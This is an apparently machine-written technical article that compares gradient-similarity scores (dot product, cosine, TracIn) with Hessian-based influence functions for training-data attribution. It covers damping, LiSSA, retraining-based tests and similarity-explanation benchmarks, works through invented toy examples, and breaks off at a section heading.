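# When plain gradient similarity matches or beats Hessian-based influence functions

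## Two ways to score a training example, and how the scores are tested

Training-data attribution methods score each training example for its effect on a trained model's behaviour at a query, which is one input or output of interest. Engineers use the scores to find wrong labels and poisoned data, select training data and explain single predictions. Two families of methods compute the scores from gradients. One compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the query. The other, the influence function, also corrects for the curvature of the training loss. The correction takes a lot of computation, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. In a fair number of experiments, the simple comparison has done as well or better.

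Suppose a user asks a language model for the boiling point of ethanol at sea level, and the model correctly answers 78 °C. Four documents in its training data might have influenced that answer. A page from a chemistry textbook gives the figure. An article on distilling whisky describes the alcohol boiling off before the water but never states a temperature. In a forum post, someone insists that ethanol boils at 100 °C. A weather report for Ohio contains the number 78 a dozen times. Which of these documents made the model more likely to answer 78 °C, and did any make it less likely?

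The obvious way to measure a training document's influence on a model's answer is to delete the document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) surveys a class of methods built on retraining. Their drawback is the compute they need, since scoring documents one at a time takes one training run per document. Gradients allow an estimate from the model already trained.

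### The gradient dot product and the gradient cosine

A loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, it is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which gives the rate at which the loss on that example would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient.

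If the gradients of two examples point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. Write $g_z$ for the loss gradient of a training example and $g_q$ for that of the query, both at the same parameters. The gradient dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$\text{dot}(q,z) = g_q \cdot g_z$$

A positive value means that training on $z$ should help with the query, and a negative value that it should hurt. The gradient cosine is the same quantity after scaling both gradients to length one, so that it always lies between −1 and 1:

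$$\text{cos}(q,z) = \frac{g_q \cdot g_z}{\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert}$$

The scaling matters because gradients vary greatly in length. Examples the model gets wrong have long gradients, so they can rank near the top or bottom for queries they have no particular connection to.

These products have been used to measure similarity between examples since 2019. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, calculated how much a small parameter change that alters a network's output for one input also alters its output for another. The result is a dot product of gradients divided by the squared length of one of them, and they derived the plain product and the cosine from it as symmetric versions. They deliberately used gradients of the network's output instead of the loss, because with noisy labels the loss gradients at the end of training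 point in more or less random directions. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, instead use the loss gradient of the training example, and call the two scores Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos.

TracIn applies the dot product to the whole course of training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, began with an exact piece of bookkeeping. If each step uses one training example, the total fall in the query's loss is the sum of the changes at each step, and each example gets the credit or blame for its own steps. For a small step the change is roughly the step size times the gradient dot product at that moment; on a small digit classifier, the estimate and the actual change correlated at 0.978. Replaying every step is impractical, so the usable version sums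 over $k$ checkpoints, the copies of the parameters $\theta_i$ that engineers save along the way, with $\eta_i$ as the step size:

$$\text{TracIn}(q,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \; g_q(\theta_i)\cdot g_z(\theta_i)$$

With the last checkpoint alone, this is the gradient dot product again, up to a constant.

### The influence function

Influence functions are much older. They come from robust statistics, where statisticians worried that one bad data point could ruin a fitted line. In the 1970s and 80s, they wanted to know how much a fit depended on each point without repeating the fit every time. Their datasets were small, and one well-known 1980 paper had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to deep learning.

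The derivation starts from a model whose parameters minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. Its gradient drags the parameters away from the old minimum, and the other examples resist, weakly where the average loss is flat and strongly where it curves steeply. The parameters settle where the two forces balance, after a shift of $-\varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss: the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ gives the change in the slope along parameter $j$ when parameter $k$ moves. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient gives the effect on the query's loss, and hence the score:

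$$\text{IF}(q,z) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they report the change in the query's loss. Without it, a positive score means that the example helps, as it does for the dot product. Removing an example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. With the minus sign dropped, replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix gives the gradient dot product.

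A toy model with two parameters shows how much the three scores can differ. The query's gradient is (3, 1). The training loss has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, so the inverse Hessian multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.25 and the second by 2. These numbers and the gradients of the four documents are invented.

| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence function |
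|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook page | (2, 1) | 7 | 0.99 | 3.5 |
| Whisky article | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.89 | 2.75 |
| Forum post | (−2, 0) | −6 | −0.95 | −1.5 |
| Weather report | (6, −8) | 10 | 0.32 | −11.5 |

The dot product ranks the weather report as the most helpful document only because its gradient is so long. The cosine ranks it third. The influence function ranks it as the most harmful of the four, because its gradient and the query's have opposite signs along the second parameter, where the loss is flat, and the inverse Hessian magnifies that disagreement. This reversal is a correction if the two curvature values are right, and an error otherwise.

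Koh and Liang found a case where the inverse Hessian corrected the scores. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for a test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 seemed to help and every 1 seemed to hurt. This was an artifact of the data, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. Many of the 7s were harmful, and the full influence function identified them. The theory holds for this kind of classifier because its loss has a single minimum, which a deep network's loss is not guaranteed to have.

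### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of $p$. Koh and Liang's classifier for all ten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) covered models with up to 52 billion parameters, for which the full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

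Besides being large, the Hessian may have no inverse, because a large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well. Engineers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, which can leave the Hessian with negative eigenvalues, or directions of negative curvature. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal.

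In practice, influence functions for deep networks use a substitute for $H$, such as the Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). The GGN keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. It has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

K-FAC approximates each layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires inverting two matrices of about a million entries each instead of one with a trillion. The approximation assumes that inputs and gradients are independent. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Hessians Matter* that this ignores, for instance, that parameters which rarely activate also rarely receive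 large gradients. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but re-measures the curvature along each of them.

LiSSA starts from a gradient $v$ and, without ever building a matrix, repeats the update $r_j = v + (I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I))\,r_{j-1}$, where $\tilde G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix estimated from a small batch of data, $\lambda$ is the damping and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Given enough rounds, $\alpha r_j$ approaches the damped inverse times $v$. Each round takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of rounds. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster.

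Whichever substitute they choose, researchers usually apply the inverse to the query's gradient once and then take a dot product with each training gradient. The extra computation beyond gradient similarity is therefore done once per query, not once for each of the millions of training examples.

### Testing the scores

The most direct test of a score is retraining. In leave-one-out retraining, the researcher removes one example, trains on the rest and records the change in the query's loss. Wei and colleagues treat variants of this as the accepted gold standard wherever the training procedure is available. Koh and Liang ran the test on their digit classifier, using a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest scores, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86,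 but they restarted from the trained parameters, which is an easier target than training from scratch. Many researchers distrust leave-one-out as a target for larger networks, where the effect of a single example can disappear in the random variation between training runs.

Removing many examples at once gives a stronger signal. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) built the linear datamodelling score (LDS) on that idea. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the scores it gives to the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation (the correlation between two rankings) between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over many queries. A value of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and a value near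 0 means that its scores don't help predict the retrained models' outputs.

As a small example, suppose the four documents are the entire training set and someone trains six models, one on each possible pair. The last column gives an invented probability that the retrained model answers 78 °C, and the other columns add up the scores from the table above.

| Training pair | Dot product | Cosine | Influence function | Probability after retraining |
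|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, whisky | 11 | 1.88 | 6.25 | 0.60 |
| Textbook, weather | 17 | 1.31 | −8 | 0.50 |
| Textbook, forum | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Whisky, weather | 14 | 1.21 | −8.75 | 0.30 |
| Whisky, forum | −2 | −0.06 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Forum, weather | 4 | −0.63 | −13 | 0.05 |

For the dot product, the predicted and actual ranks of the six pairs differ by 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The squared differences sum to 18, so Spearman's formula gives $1 - 6\cdot 18/(6\cdot 35) = 0.49$. The cosine scores 0.94 and the influence function 0.71. Other invented probabilities could change the order of the three methods. Because only ranks count and all subsets have the same size, multiplying every score by a positive constant or adding the same number to each does not change the LDS.

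Retraining on subsets takes a lot of compute, but the same retrained models can be used to test every method on every query. Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 models are needed. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, which weights a network's parameters unequally when computing attribution scores, averages the LDS over 500 generated queries in its 2025 experiments on diffusion models.

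The LDS also misses interactions between examples, because it adds up their individual scores. Two documents that repeat the same fact may matter a great deal together but hardly at all individually. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a predictor that allows for such interactions. Its predictions correlated at 0.738 with the results of retraining, but its LDS, which uses only one additive score per group of examples, was 0.386. Dot products and influence functions are both additive, so the LDS still compares them fairly. If both have a low LDS, it may be that no additive score could have done well.

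Two other tests take less compute because they avoid retraining. In the first, researchers change the labels of, say, 10% of the training examples, train a model on the altered data and rank the examples by self-influence, which is an example's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled example tends to be an outlier with a strong effect on its own prediction, so a good method should rank the planted errors near the top. Researchers then measure the share of these errors that appear in the first 10 or 20% of the list. A random order would put about 20% of them in the first 20%. Koh and Liang ran this test on spam emails, and Pruthi and colleagues later ran it on images.

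The other test that needs little compute is fact tracing. The query is a fact from the model's output, and the right answers are the training texts that support it. A method does well if it ranks those texts above the rest.

Only retraining measures how the training data affected the model. An example with a wrong label has a large gradient more or less by construction, so a method can find it without predicting how the model behaves on other inputs. Fact tracing is scored by whether the content matches, so the textbook page in the ethanol case would count as a correct find even if the model had learned the figure from a thousand other pages and deleting this one would have changed nothing.

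## Gradient similarity as an influence function with the identity in place of the Hessian

When an example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the parameters shift by $\delta$ until the resulting change in the training gradient, $H\delta$, cancels the added gradient $\varepsilon g_z$, so $H\delta = -\varepsilon g_z$. Solving for $\delta$ and multiplying by the query's gradient $g_q$ gives the influence function's score, $g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$, up to the factor $-\varepsilon$.

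Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix $I$ changes the move to $\delta = -\varepsilon g_z$, directly against the example's gradient, and the score to $g_q \cdot g_z$, the gradient dot product. The identity describes a loss that curves equally in every direction, so moving one parameter never changes the slope along another. Any positive multiple of the identity would rank examples the same way, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) make this substitution explicitly in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, arguing that approximations to the inverse Hessian of a deep network can be unstable, with errors that are hard to quantify.

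A two-parameter example shows what the substitution changes. Suppose the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, so the loss curves sharply along the first parameter and only slightly along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and training examples $a$ and $b$ have gradients (2, 0.2) and (0.5, 1).

| Score | Steep direction | Flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, $a$ | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
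| Dot product, $b$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Influence function, $a$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Influence function, $b$ | 0.125 | 4 | 4.125 |

The dot product ranks $a$ first, while the influence function ranks $b$ first. Both scores start from the same products of gradient entries, but the influence function then divides the steep column by 4 and the flat column by 0.25. This favors $b$ because most of its overlap with the query is in the flat column.

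### The Hessian's eigenvectors

Real Hessians are not diagonal, but a change of axes makes them so. The new axes are the eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of the Hessian, directions in parameter space along which the loss curves independently of the others. The eigenvalue $h_j$ is the curvature along $v_j$. Splitting both gradients into components along these directions turns the two scores into two sums over the same terms:

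$$g_q\cdot g_z = \sum_j (g_q\cdot v_j)(g_z\cdot v_j), \qquad g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z = \sum_j \frac{(g_q\cdot v_j)(g_z\cdot v_j)}{h_j}$$

Each term measures how far the two gradients agree along one direction. The dot product weights every direction equally, while the influence function divides by the curvature, so flat directions get the most weight. An overlap along a direction with curvature 0.001 counts a million times as much as an equal overlap along a direction with curvature 1,000. Small errors in estimating a low curvature therefore distort the influence score a lot. If the true curvature is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002, that direction gets half the weight it should.

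A negative eigenvalue is worse because it reverses the sign of a direction's contribution to the score. If two gradients agree along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.5, dividing by −0.5 makes their contribution negative, even though a descent step using $g_z$ along that direction still lowers the query's loss. This is one reason to use the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian.

The remaining methods in this section can all be written with a weight $w(h)$ in place of $1/h$. In the example, $a$ leads $b$ by 1.5 along the steep direction and trails it by 0.8 along the flat one, so $b$ ranks first whenever the flat direction's weight is more than 1.5/0.8 = 1.875 times the steep direction's. This ratio is 1 for the dot product, which ranks $a$ first, and 16 for the influence function, which ranks $b$ first.

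### Damping

Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before the division, so the weight becomes $1/(h+\lambda)$. Multiplying all scores by $\lambda$ leaves the ranking alone and gives a form that is easier to read, which Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, use:

$$w(h) = \frac{\lambda}{h+\lambda}$$

Directions with eigenvalues far below $\lambda$ get a weight close to 1, and those with eigenvalues far above $\lambda$ get a weight close to 0. If $\lambda$ is far above the largest eigenvalue, every weight is close to 1 and the ranking is the same as the dot product's.

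In the example, the ratio of the two weights is $(4+\lambda)/(0.25+\lambda)$, which falls from 16 towards 1 as the damping grows. It reaches 1.875, where $a$ and $b$ score equally, at $\lambda \approx 4.04$. At $\lambda = 1$ the influence function scores $b$ above $a$, by 0.90 to 0.56. At $\lambda = 10$ it scores $a$ above $b$, by 0.16 to 0.13. At $\lambda = 100$ the scores multiplied by $\lambda$ are 2.12 for $a$ and 1.48 for $b$, close to the dot products of 2.2 and 1.5.

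How much damping a large model needs before its influence function approximates the gradient dot product depends on the eigenvalues of its Gauss-Newton matrix, which Klochkov and Liu estimated for several models. The largest eigenvalue was about 270 for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, about 1,600 for the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-1, and about 5,600 for Mistral, a language model of the same size. They used a damping of 5 in their examples. With that damping, the steepest direction in Llama-1 gets about 0.3% of the weight of a flat one, so the influence function still differs considerably from the dot product.

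The damped inverse Hessian is close to the identity in nearly all the other directions, though. The average eigenvalue of Llama-1 was about 0.0000057, so the eigenvalues sum to roughly 40,000. At most 8,000 of the 7 billion directions can then have a curvature of 5 or more. The rest get weights between one half and 1, and the great majority of those weights are very near 1. Influence with this much damping is roughly a gradient dot product with a few thousand steep directions mostly removed.

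The difference could still be large. For models that predict a probability for each class or word, the Gauss-Newton matrix also describes how much the gradients vary when the labels come from the model's own predictions. Klochkov and Liu infer that training gradients probably have large components along the steep directions. If so, those few thousand directions could account for much of each gradient's length.

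### A limited number of training steps

The influence function predicts where the parameters would settle if training continued until they stopped moving. Real training stops earlier. To see what difference that makes, start at the minimum of a quadratic loss, give $z$ the extra weight $\varepsilon$, and take gradient-descent steps of size $\eta$. If $\delta_t$ is the distance from the old minimum after $t$ steps, then

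$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\,(H\delta_t + \varepsilon g_z), \qquad \delta_0 = 0$$

The first step moves the parameters by $-\eta\varepsilon g_z$, with no Hessian in it, because the slope of the average loss is still zero at the old minimum. Later steps also feel the pull back towards that minimum, which grows with the distance and with the curvature. Adding up $T$ steps along a direction with eigenvalue $h$ gives a geometric series:

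$$w(h) = \eta\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta h)^j = \frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

If $\eta h T$ is small, the curvature has had little time to affect the weight, which is close to $\eta T$. When this holds in every direction, the score is approximately $\eta T$ times the dot product. If $T$ is large and $\eta h$ lies between 0 and 2, $(1-\eta h)^T$ approaches 0 and the weight approaches $1/h$, as in the influence function. Steep directions reach this limit in far fewer steps than flat ones.

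With $\eta = 0.1$, the example goes through both stages:

| Steps | Weight, steep direction | Weight, flat direction | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.218 | 0.385 | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.476 | 0.556 | 0.591 |
| 10 | 0.248 | 0.895 | 0.676 | 1.019 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 3.682 | 1.236 | 3.807 |
| No limit | 0.250 | 4.000 | 1.300 | 4.125 |

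After ten steps the steep direction has almost reached its final weight, while the flat one is less than a quarter of the way there. The order changes between steps 4 and 5, so here the dot product is the better guide for three more steps of training and the influence function is better for a hundred.

Nearly the same formula can be derived without assuming that training starts at the minimum. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) consider ordinary training with random batches and ask how the final parameters would change if one example had slightly less weight throughout. The exact answer requires storing the parameters at every training step and differentiating through all the steps, which is called unrolling. They simplify this by assuming that the Hessian and the example's gradient have the same average at every step and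 are statistically independent from step to step. The resulting weight is $(1-e^{-\eta T h})/h$, which is nearly identical to the one above when the steps are small.

This gives damping a meaning. With positive curvature, no direction can have a weight above $\eta T$ after $T$ small steps, and damping likewise caps every weight at $1/\lambda$. Setting the two caps equal gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\eta T}$$

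Bae and colleagues propose setting the damping, which researchers otherwise tune by hand, to 1/(step size × number of steps). A run of 100 steps of size 0.1 then corresponds to a damping of 0.1, and a shorter run corresponds to more damping. Under this reading, a heavily damped influence function describes a model that has barely trained, and it approaches a scaled gradient dot product as the damping grows.

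The match between the number of steps and the damping is only approximate. In the example, four steps of size 0.1 correspond to a damping of 2.5. With that damping $b$ ranks first, but after the four steps $a$ does. The damped ranking changes between the damping values for two and three steps, while the ranking from the steps changes between four and five.

A single average Hessian is also a crude description of a long training run. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, therefore splits training into segments with separate averages. The influence function roughly corresponds to using one segment. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that unrolling can account for batch order, which an influence function ignores.

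### LiSSA stopped early

If LiSSA starts from $r_0 = v$ and uses no damping, its estimate of $H^{-1}v$ after $j$ rounds is

$$\alpha r_j = \alpha\left[I + (I-\alpha H) + (I-\alpha H)^2 + \dots + (I-\alpha H)^j\right]v$$

LiSSA's first term is $\alpha v$. If $v$ is the query's gradient and LiSSA stops there, multiplying by a training gradient gives $\alpha$ times the dot product of the two gradients. Each further round adds a correction for curvature. The sum is the same geometric series as for the training steps, with $\alpha$ as the step size, so $j$ rounds of LiSSA give the same weights as $j+1$ steps of gradient descent. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no damping, LiSSA ranks $a$ first after three rounds and $b$ first after four.

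Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, proved this equivalence for the related problem of tuning hyperparameters, the settings that stay fixed during training, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. The derivative of the validation loss with respect to a hyperparameter contains the same inverse Hessian. If the hyperparameter is the weight of one training example, the derivative is the influence function with a minus sign. They showed that differentiating through gradient steps that start at the optimum gives the truncated series for the inverse, and that the identity corresponds to a single step. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) restates the result for any step size and notes that the loss need not be quadratic. Gradient steps that start at an optimum don't move the parameters,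 so the Hessian is the same at every step.

Researchers had already used the identity in place of the Hessian to tune hyperparameters, and Lorraine and colleagues cite seven earlier works that did so, the oldest from 2016. In one of their experiments, they trained a network to distort training images so that an image classifier would generalise better. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% with the identity and 94.6% with three terms of the Neumann series. Conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method for solving linear equations, was unstable and did worse than the identity. These figures measure the tuned model's accuracy, not the accuracy of the derivative for each hyperparameter, so they don't show that the identity would rank training examples well.

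LiSSA can end up near the dot product by accident. The step size $\alpha$ must be small enough for the steepest direction, or the series diverges. Koh and Liang handled this by scaling the loss down until no eigenvalue exceeded 1. With a small $\alpha$, flat directions need many rounds to converge. For Mistral with a damping of 5, Klochkov and Liu recommend a step size of 0.0002 and at least 2,000 rounds. Stopping after $T$ rounds has about the same effect as a damping of $1/(\alpha T)$, so stopping after 100 would be like using a damping of 50. A researcher who stops that early and finds that influence functions perform no better than dot products has compared two methods that differ mainly in the steepest directions.

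Klochkov and Liu show that LiSSA can also diverge when each round's batch has too few examples, even if the step size is right. A run that diverges gives neither the influence function nor the dot product. For ResNet-18, they recommend at least 100 examples per batch.

### One hypothetical step on a training example

*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes the two scores as predictions of how much the query's loss would fall if the trained model took one more training step on a single example $z$. With ordinary gradient descent, the loss falls by about the step size times the dot product of the query's gradient $g_q$ and the example's gradient $g_z$, as in TracIn. Newton's method instead moves the parameters by $-H^{-1}g_z$, where $H$ is the Hessian, so the loss falls by about $g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$, the influence function.

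In the example, a gradient step of size 0.1 on $b$ moves the parameters by (−0.05, −0.1). A Newton step on $b$ moves them by (−0.125, −4), a long way along the flat direction, where the average training loss rises slowly. Only the Newton step takes the other training examples into account, through $H$, the Hessian of the loss on all the training examples.

Most language models train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update separately, so their updates are neither plain gradient steps nor Newton steps. When Guu and colleagues fine-tuned language models, they found that TracIn often predicted loss curves with a reasonable shape but the wrong scale, so they multiplied its predictions by the best-fitting constant before comparing methods. Unlike a single constant, Adam's separate factors can change a ranking, because they act like another matrix between the two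 gradients.

Wei and colleagues derive both the gradient dot product and the influence function from one minimisation. To estimate how further training would change a model when only the finished model is available, they approximate the training loss near the current parameters and add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$ on the parameter change $\Delta\theta$. If the approximation is linear, the best change is the gradient divided by $-\lambda$, and the difference made by leaving out one example gives the dot product divided by $\lambda$. If the approximation also includes the curvature, the same calculation gives the influence function with damping $\lambda$. The penalty is the damping in both cases, but in the dot product it acts only as a step size.

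This derivation doesn't assume a convex loss or a model at its minimum, but $\lambda$ must be larger than minus the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If that eigenvalue is −0.5, for example, the damping must be above 0.5. Otherwise the approximate loss falls without limit in some direction, so there is no best move. For a model that has not converged, the formula also has an extra term, the example's Hessian times the move that further training on all the data would make. Earlier work drops this term on the grounds that it is small near a minimum. In their experiments, the accuracy of the dot product and the cosine decayed with further training, as the table of steps would suggest.

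### The cosine before and after preconditioning

In the example, the gradient cosine is 0.77 for $a$ and 0.95 for $b$, so it ranks $b$ higher, as the influence function does and the dot product does not. The cosine matches the influence function here only by luck, because it divides out the length of $a$'s gradient, which happens to be large along the steep direction, where the influence function discounts it too. If the two curvatures were swapped, the influence function would score $a$ at 8.05 and $b$ at 2.25, but the cosines would not change. The cosine can't substitute for the Hessian because it uses no information about it.

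The same normalisation is possible with the inverse Hessian in place. Preconditioning means multiplying gradients by such a matrix before comparing them, and the preconditioned cosine is

$$\frac{g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z}{\sqrt{g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_q}\;\sqrt{g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_z}}$$

The quantities under the roots are the self-influences of the query and the training example. In the example, the score is 0.59 for $a$ and 0.99 for $b$. A training example that strongly affects its own loss, as outliers tend to, no longer ranks high for every query.

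Klochkov and Liu compared plain and preconditioned cosines on 20 sentences, ten statements of fact and a paraphrase of each. They used gradients from OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a damping of 5. Preconditioning generally lowered the cosine between unrelated sentences and made the paraphrases stand out consistently. They explain that steep directions hold what most text has in common, such as sentence structure, while flat directions hold more specific content. Search engines do something similar when they give less weight to words that occur in every document. Klochkov and Liu show that the influence function is a version of that weighting for a simple model that ignores word order.

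The experiment used only twenty sentences, written by another language model, and Klochkov and Liu offer their account of steep and flat directions as speculation. A paraphrase that scores high also need not have taught the model anything. Still, the experiment suggests a weakness the dot product would have if they are right, which is that it would rate two texts as similar because both are in English.

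### When the identity is exactly right

The two scores give the same ranking for every query if the loss has the same positive curvature in all directions. In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over inputs $x$, so this happens if the input features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variances. The rankings also match for a single query if its gradient lies along an eigenvector of the Hessian, because the influence function then divides every score by the same eigenvalue. In the example, for a query with gradient (1, 0), $a$ and $b$ have dot products of 2 and 0.5 and influences of 0.5 and 0.125.

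As the example shows, a diagonal Hessian isn't enough to justify replacing it with the identity. Lorraine and colleagues plotted the inverse Hessian of a small network that predicts house prices and cited its dominant diagonal as a reason to use the identity. The dominant diagonal justifies ignoring interactions between parameters, but the diagonal entries would also have to be roughly equal.

Changing the units of the parameters can make the dot product equal the influence score. If we replace the first parameter in the example with twice its value and the second with half its value, and rewrite the model so that its predictions stay the same, the Hessian becomes the identity. The query's gradient becomes (0.5, 2), $a$'s becomes (1, 0.4) and $b$'s becomes (0.25, 2). The dot products are now 1.3 and 4.125, the same as the earlier influence scores, and the plain cosines are 0.59 and 0.99.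 The influence function gives the same answer in either set of units, but the dot product depends on the choice of parameters. It works best where that choice, an optimiser or a normalisation layer has already evened out the curvature.

Two small experiments with linear classifiers differ in whether they meet this condition. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 150 points, ten of them mislabeled, with two features each, and found a near-perfect correlation between the dot product and the influence function. Koh and Liang's classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s used each pixel as a feature, and leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training 7 look helpful. For a classifier of this type, the Hessian is a weighted average of $xx^{\top}$. Its eigenvalues can easily be similar in size with two features on similar scales, but not with hundreds of nonnegative pixels, many of which are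 dark in almost every image while others are bright together.

Yang and colleagues make a narrower claim for the dot product, that it reliably gives the sign of an example's influence even if the size is wrong. The digits are a counterexample, since the dot product got the sign wrong for many of the 7s. They also name a failure case, a model far from convergence, whose gradients may be too noisy to compare. In the quadratic calculation, the dot product is most accurate when little training remains, which can mean a single step for a model at a minimum of the loss.

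## Tests of whether the chosen examples look relevant

The algebra shows when the dot product and the influence function rank training examples alike, but not which ranking is more useful for explaining a prediction. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, ran an early comparison for this purpose and recommended the gradient cosine. They were interested in explanations of the form "this image is a cat because similar images in the training data were cats". Such an explanation fails if the training image is a dog, however much that image affected the model's parameters.

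### Three tests

Hanawa and colleagues describe their three tests as minimal requirements. They advise against using a method that fails any of them, but passing all three does not prove that a method is good.

The model randomisation test checks whether the scores depend on the model. For each query, the researchers score the training examples with the trained network and again with a copy whose parameters are random. The rank correlation between the two lists should be close to zero. A correlation near one suggests that the method mostly compares the inputs and ignores what the network has learned.

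In the identical class test, the top-scoring training example must have the label that the model predicted for the query, even if that prediction was wrong.

The identical subclass test is harder. The researchers randomly divide the original classes into two groups, A and B, and train a model only to tell A from B. Cats, frogs and trucks might all end up in A. If the query is a cat that the model correctly puts in A, the top training example must also be a cat to pass. No method can pass if the model has learned nothing about the original classes, so the researchers also plot the hidden layers. The subclasses form clusters, though vague ones in some datasets.

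The experiments used two image datasets (the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10), two text datasets (questions and news headlines) and two tables of numerical features. The models trained on each were a logistic regression and a neural network with 1,000 to 27,000 parameters, plus MobileNetV2, which has 2.2 million parameters, for CIFAR-10. The training sets had between 423 and 6,000 examples, and every test was run ten times.

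### Success rates

The comparison covers fourteen scores. Nine compare the raw inputs, the activations of the last hidden layer or those of all hidden layers, each by dot product, cosine or Euclidean distance. The other five use loss gradients: the dot product, the cosine, the influence function, relative influence and the Fisher kernel. Relative influence is the normalised influence function that the previous section called the preconditioned cosine. The Fisher kernel puts the inverse of the Fisher information matrix between the two gradients. For a classifier, this matrix is the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix.

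The table gives average success rates in percent. Hanawa and colleagues tried the normalised Fisher kernel as a fix, and its figures are averages of their twelve individual results.

| What the score compares | Dot product, class | Dot product, subclass | Cosine, class | Cosine, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 34 | 35 | 67 | 62 |
| Last hidden layer | 58 | 28 | 89 | 64 |
| All hidden layers | 63 | 49 | 87 | 74 |
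| Loss gradients | 70 | 40 | 99.6 | 75 |
| Gradients with inverse Hessian | 37 | 31 | 78 | 66 |
| Gradients with inverse Fisher matrix | 23 | 18 | 96 | 71 |

Euclidean distance did about as well as the cosine, scoring 62% and 64% on raw inputs, 88% and 63% on the last hidden layer, and 85% and 69% on all hidden layers. The gradient cosine had the highest average on both tests. The cosine of the last hidden layer, which needs no gradients, beat the influence function by a wide margin.

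All five gradient scores passed the randomisation test, as did the cosine and distance on the last hidden layer. Comparisons of raw inputs fail automatically. Scores on all hidden layers also failed, with correlations of almost 0.8 on the digits. The test is easy to pass, because even a method that returned random numbers would have a correlation near zero.

Hanawa and colleagues compared the gradient dot product with the influence function on twelve combinations of dataset and model. They left out MobileNetV2 because inverting its Hessian took too long. The dot product had the higher success rate in all twelve on the identical class test and in ten on the subclass test. On the class test with the small CIFAR-10 network, the dot product succeeded 71% of the time and the influence function 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

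### Long gradients

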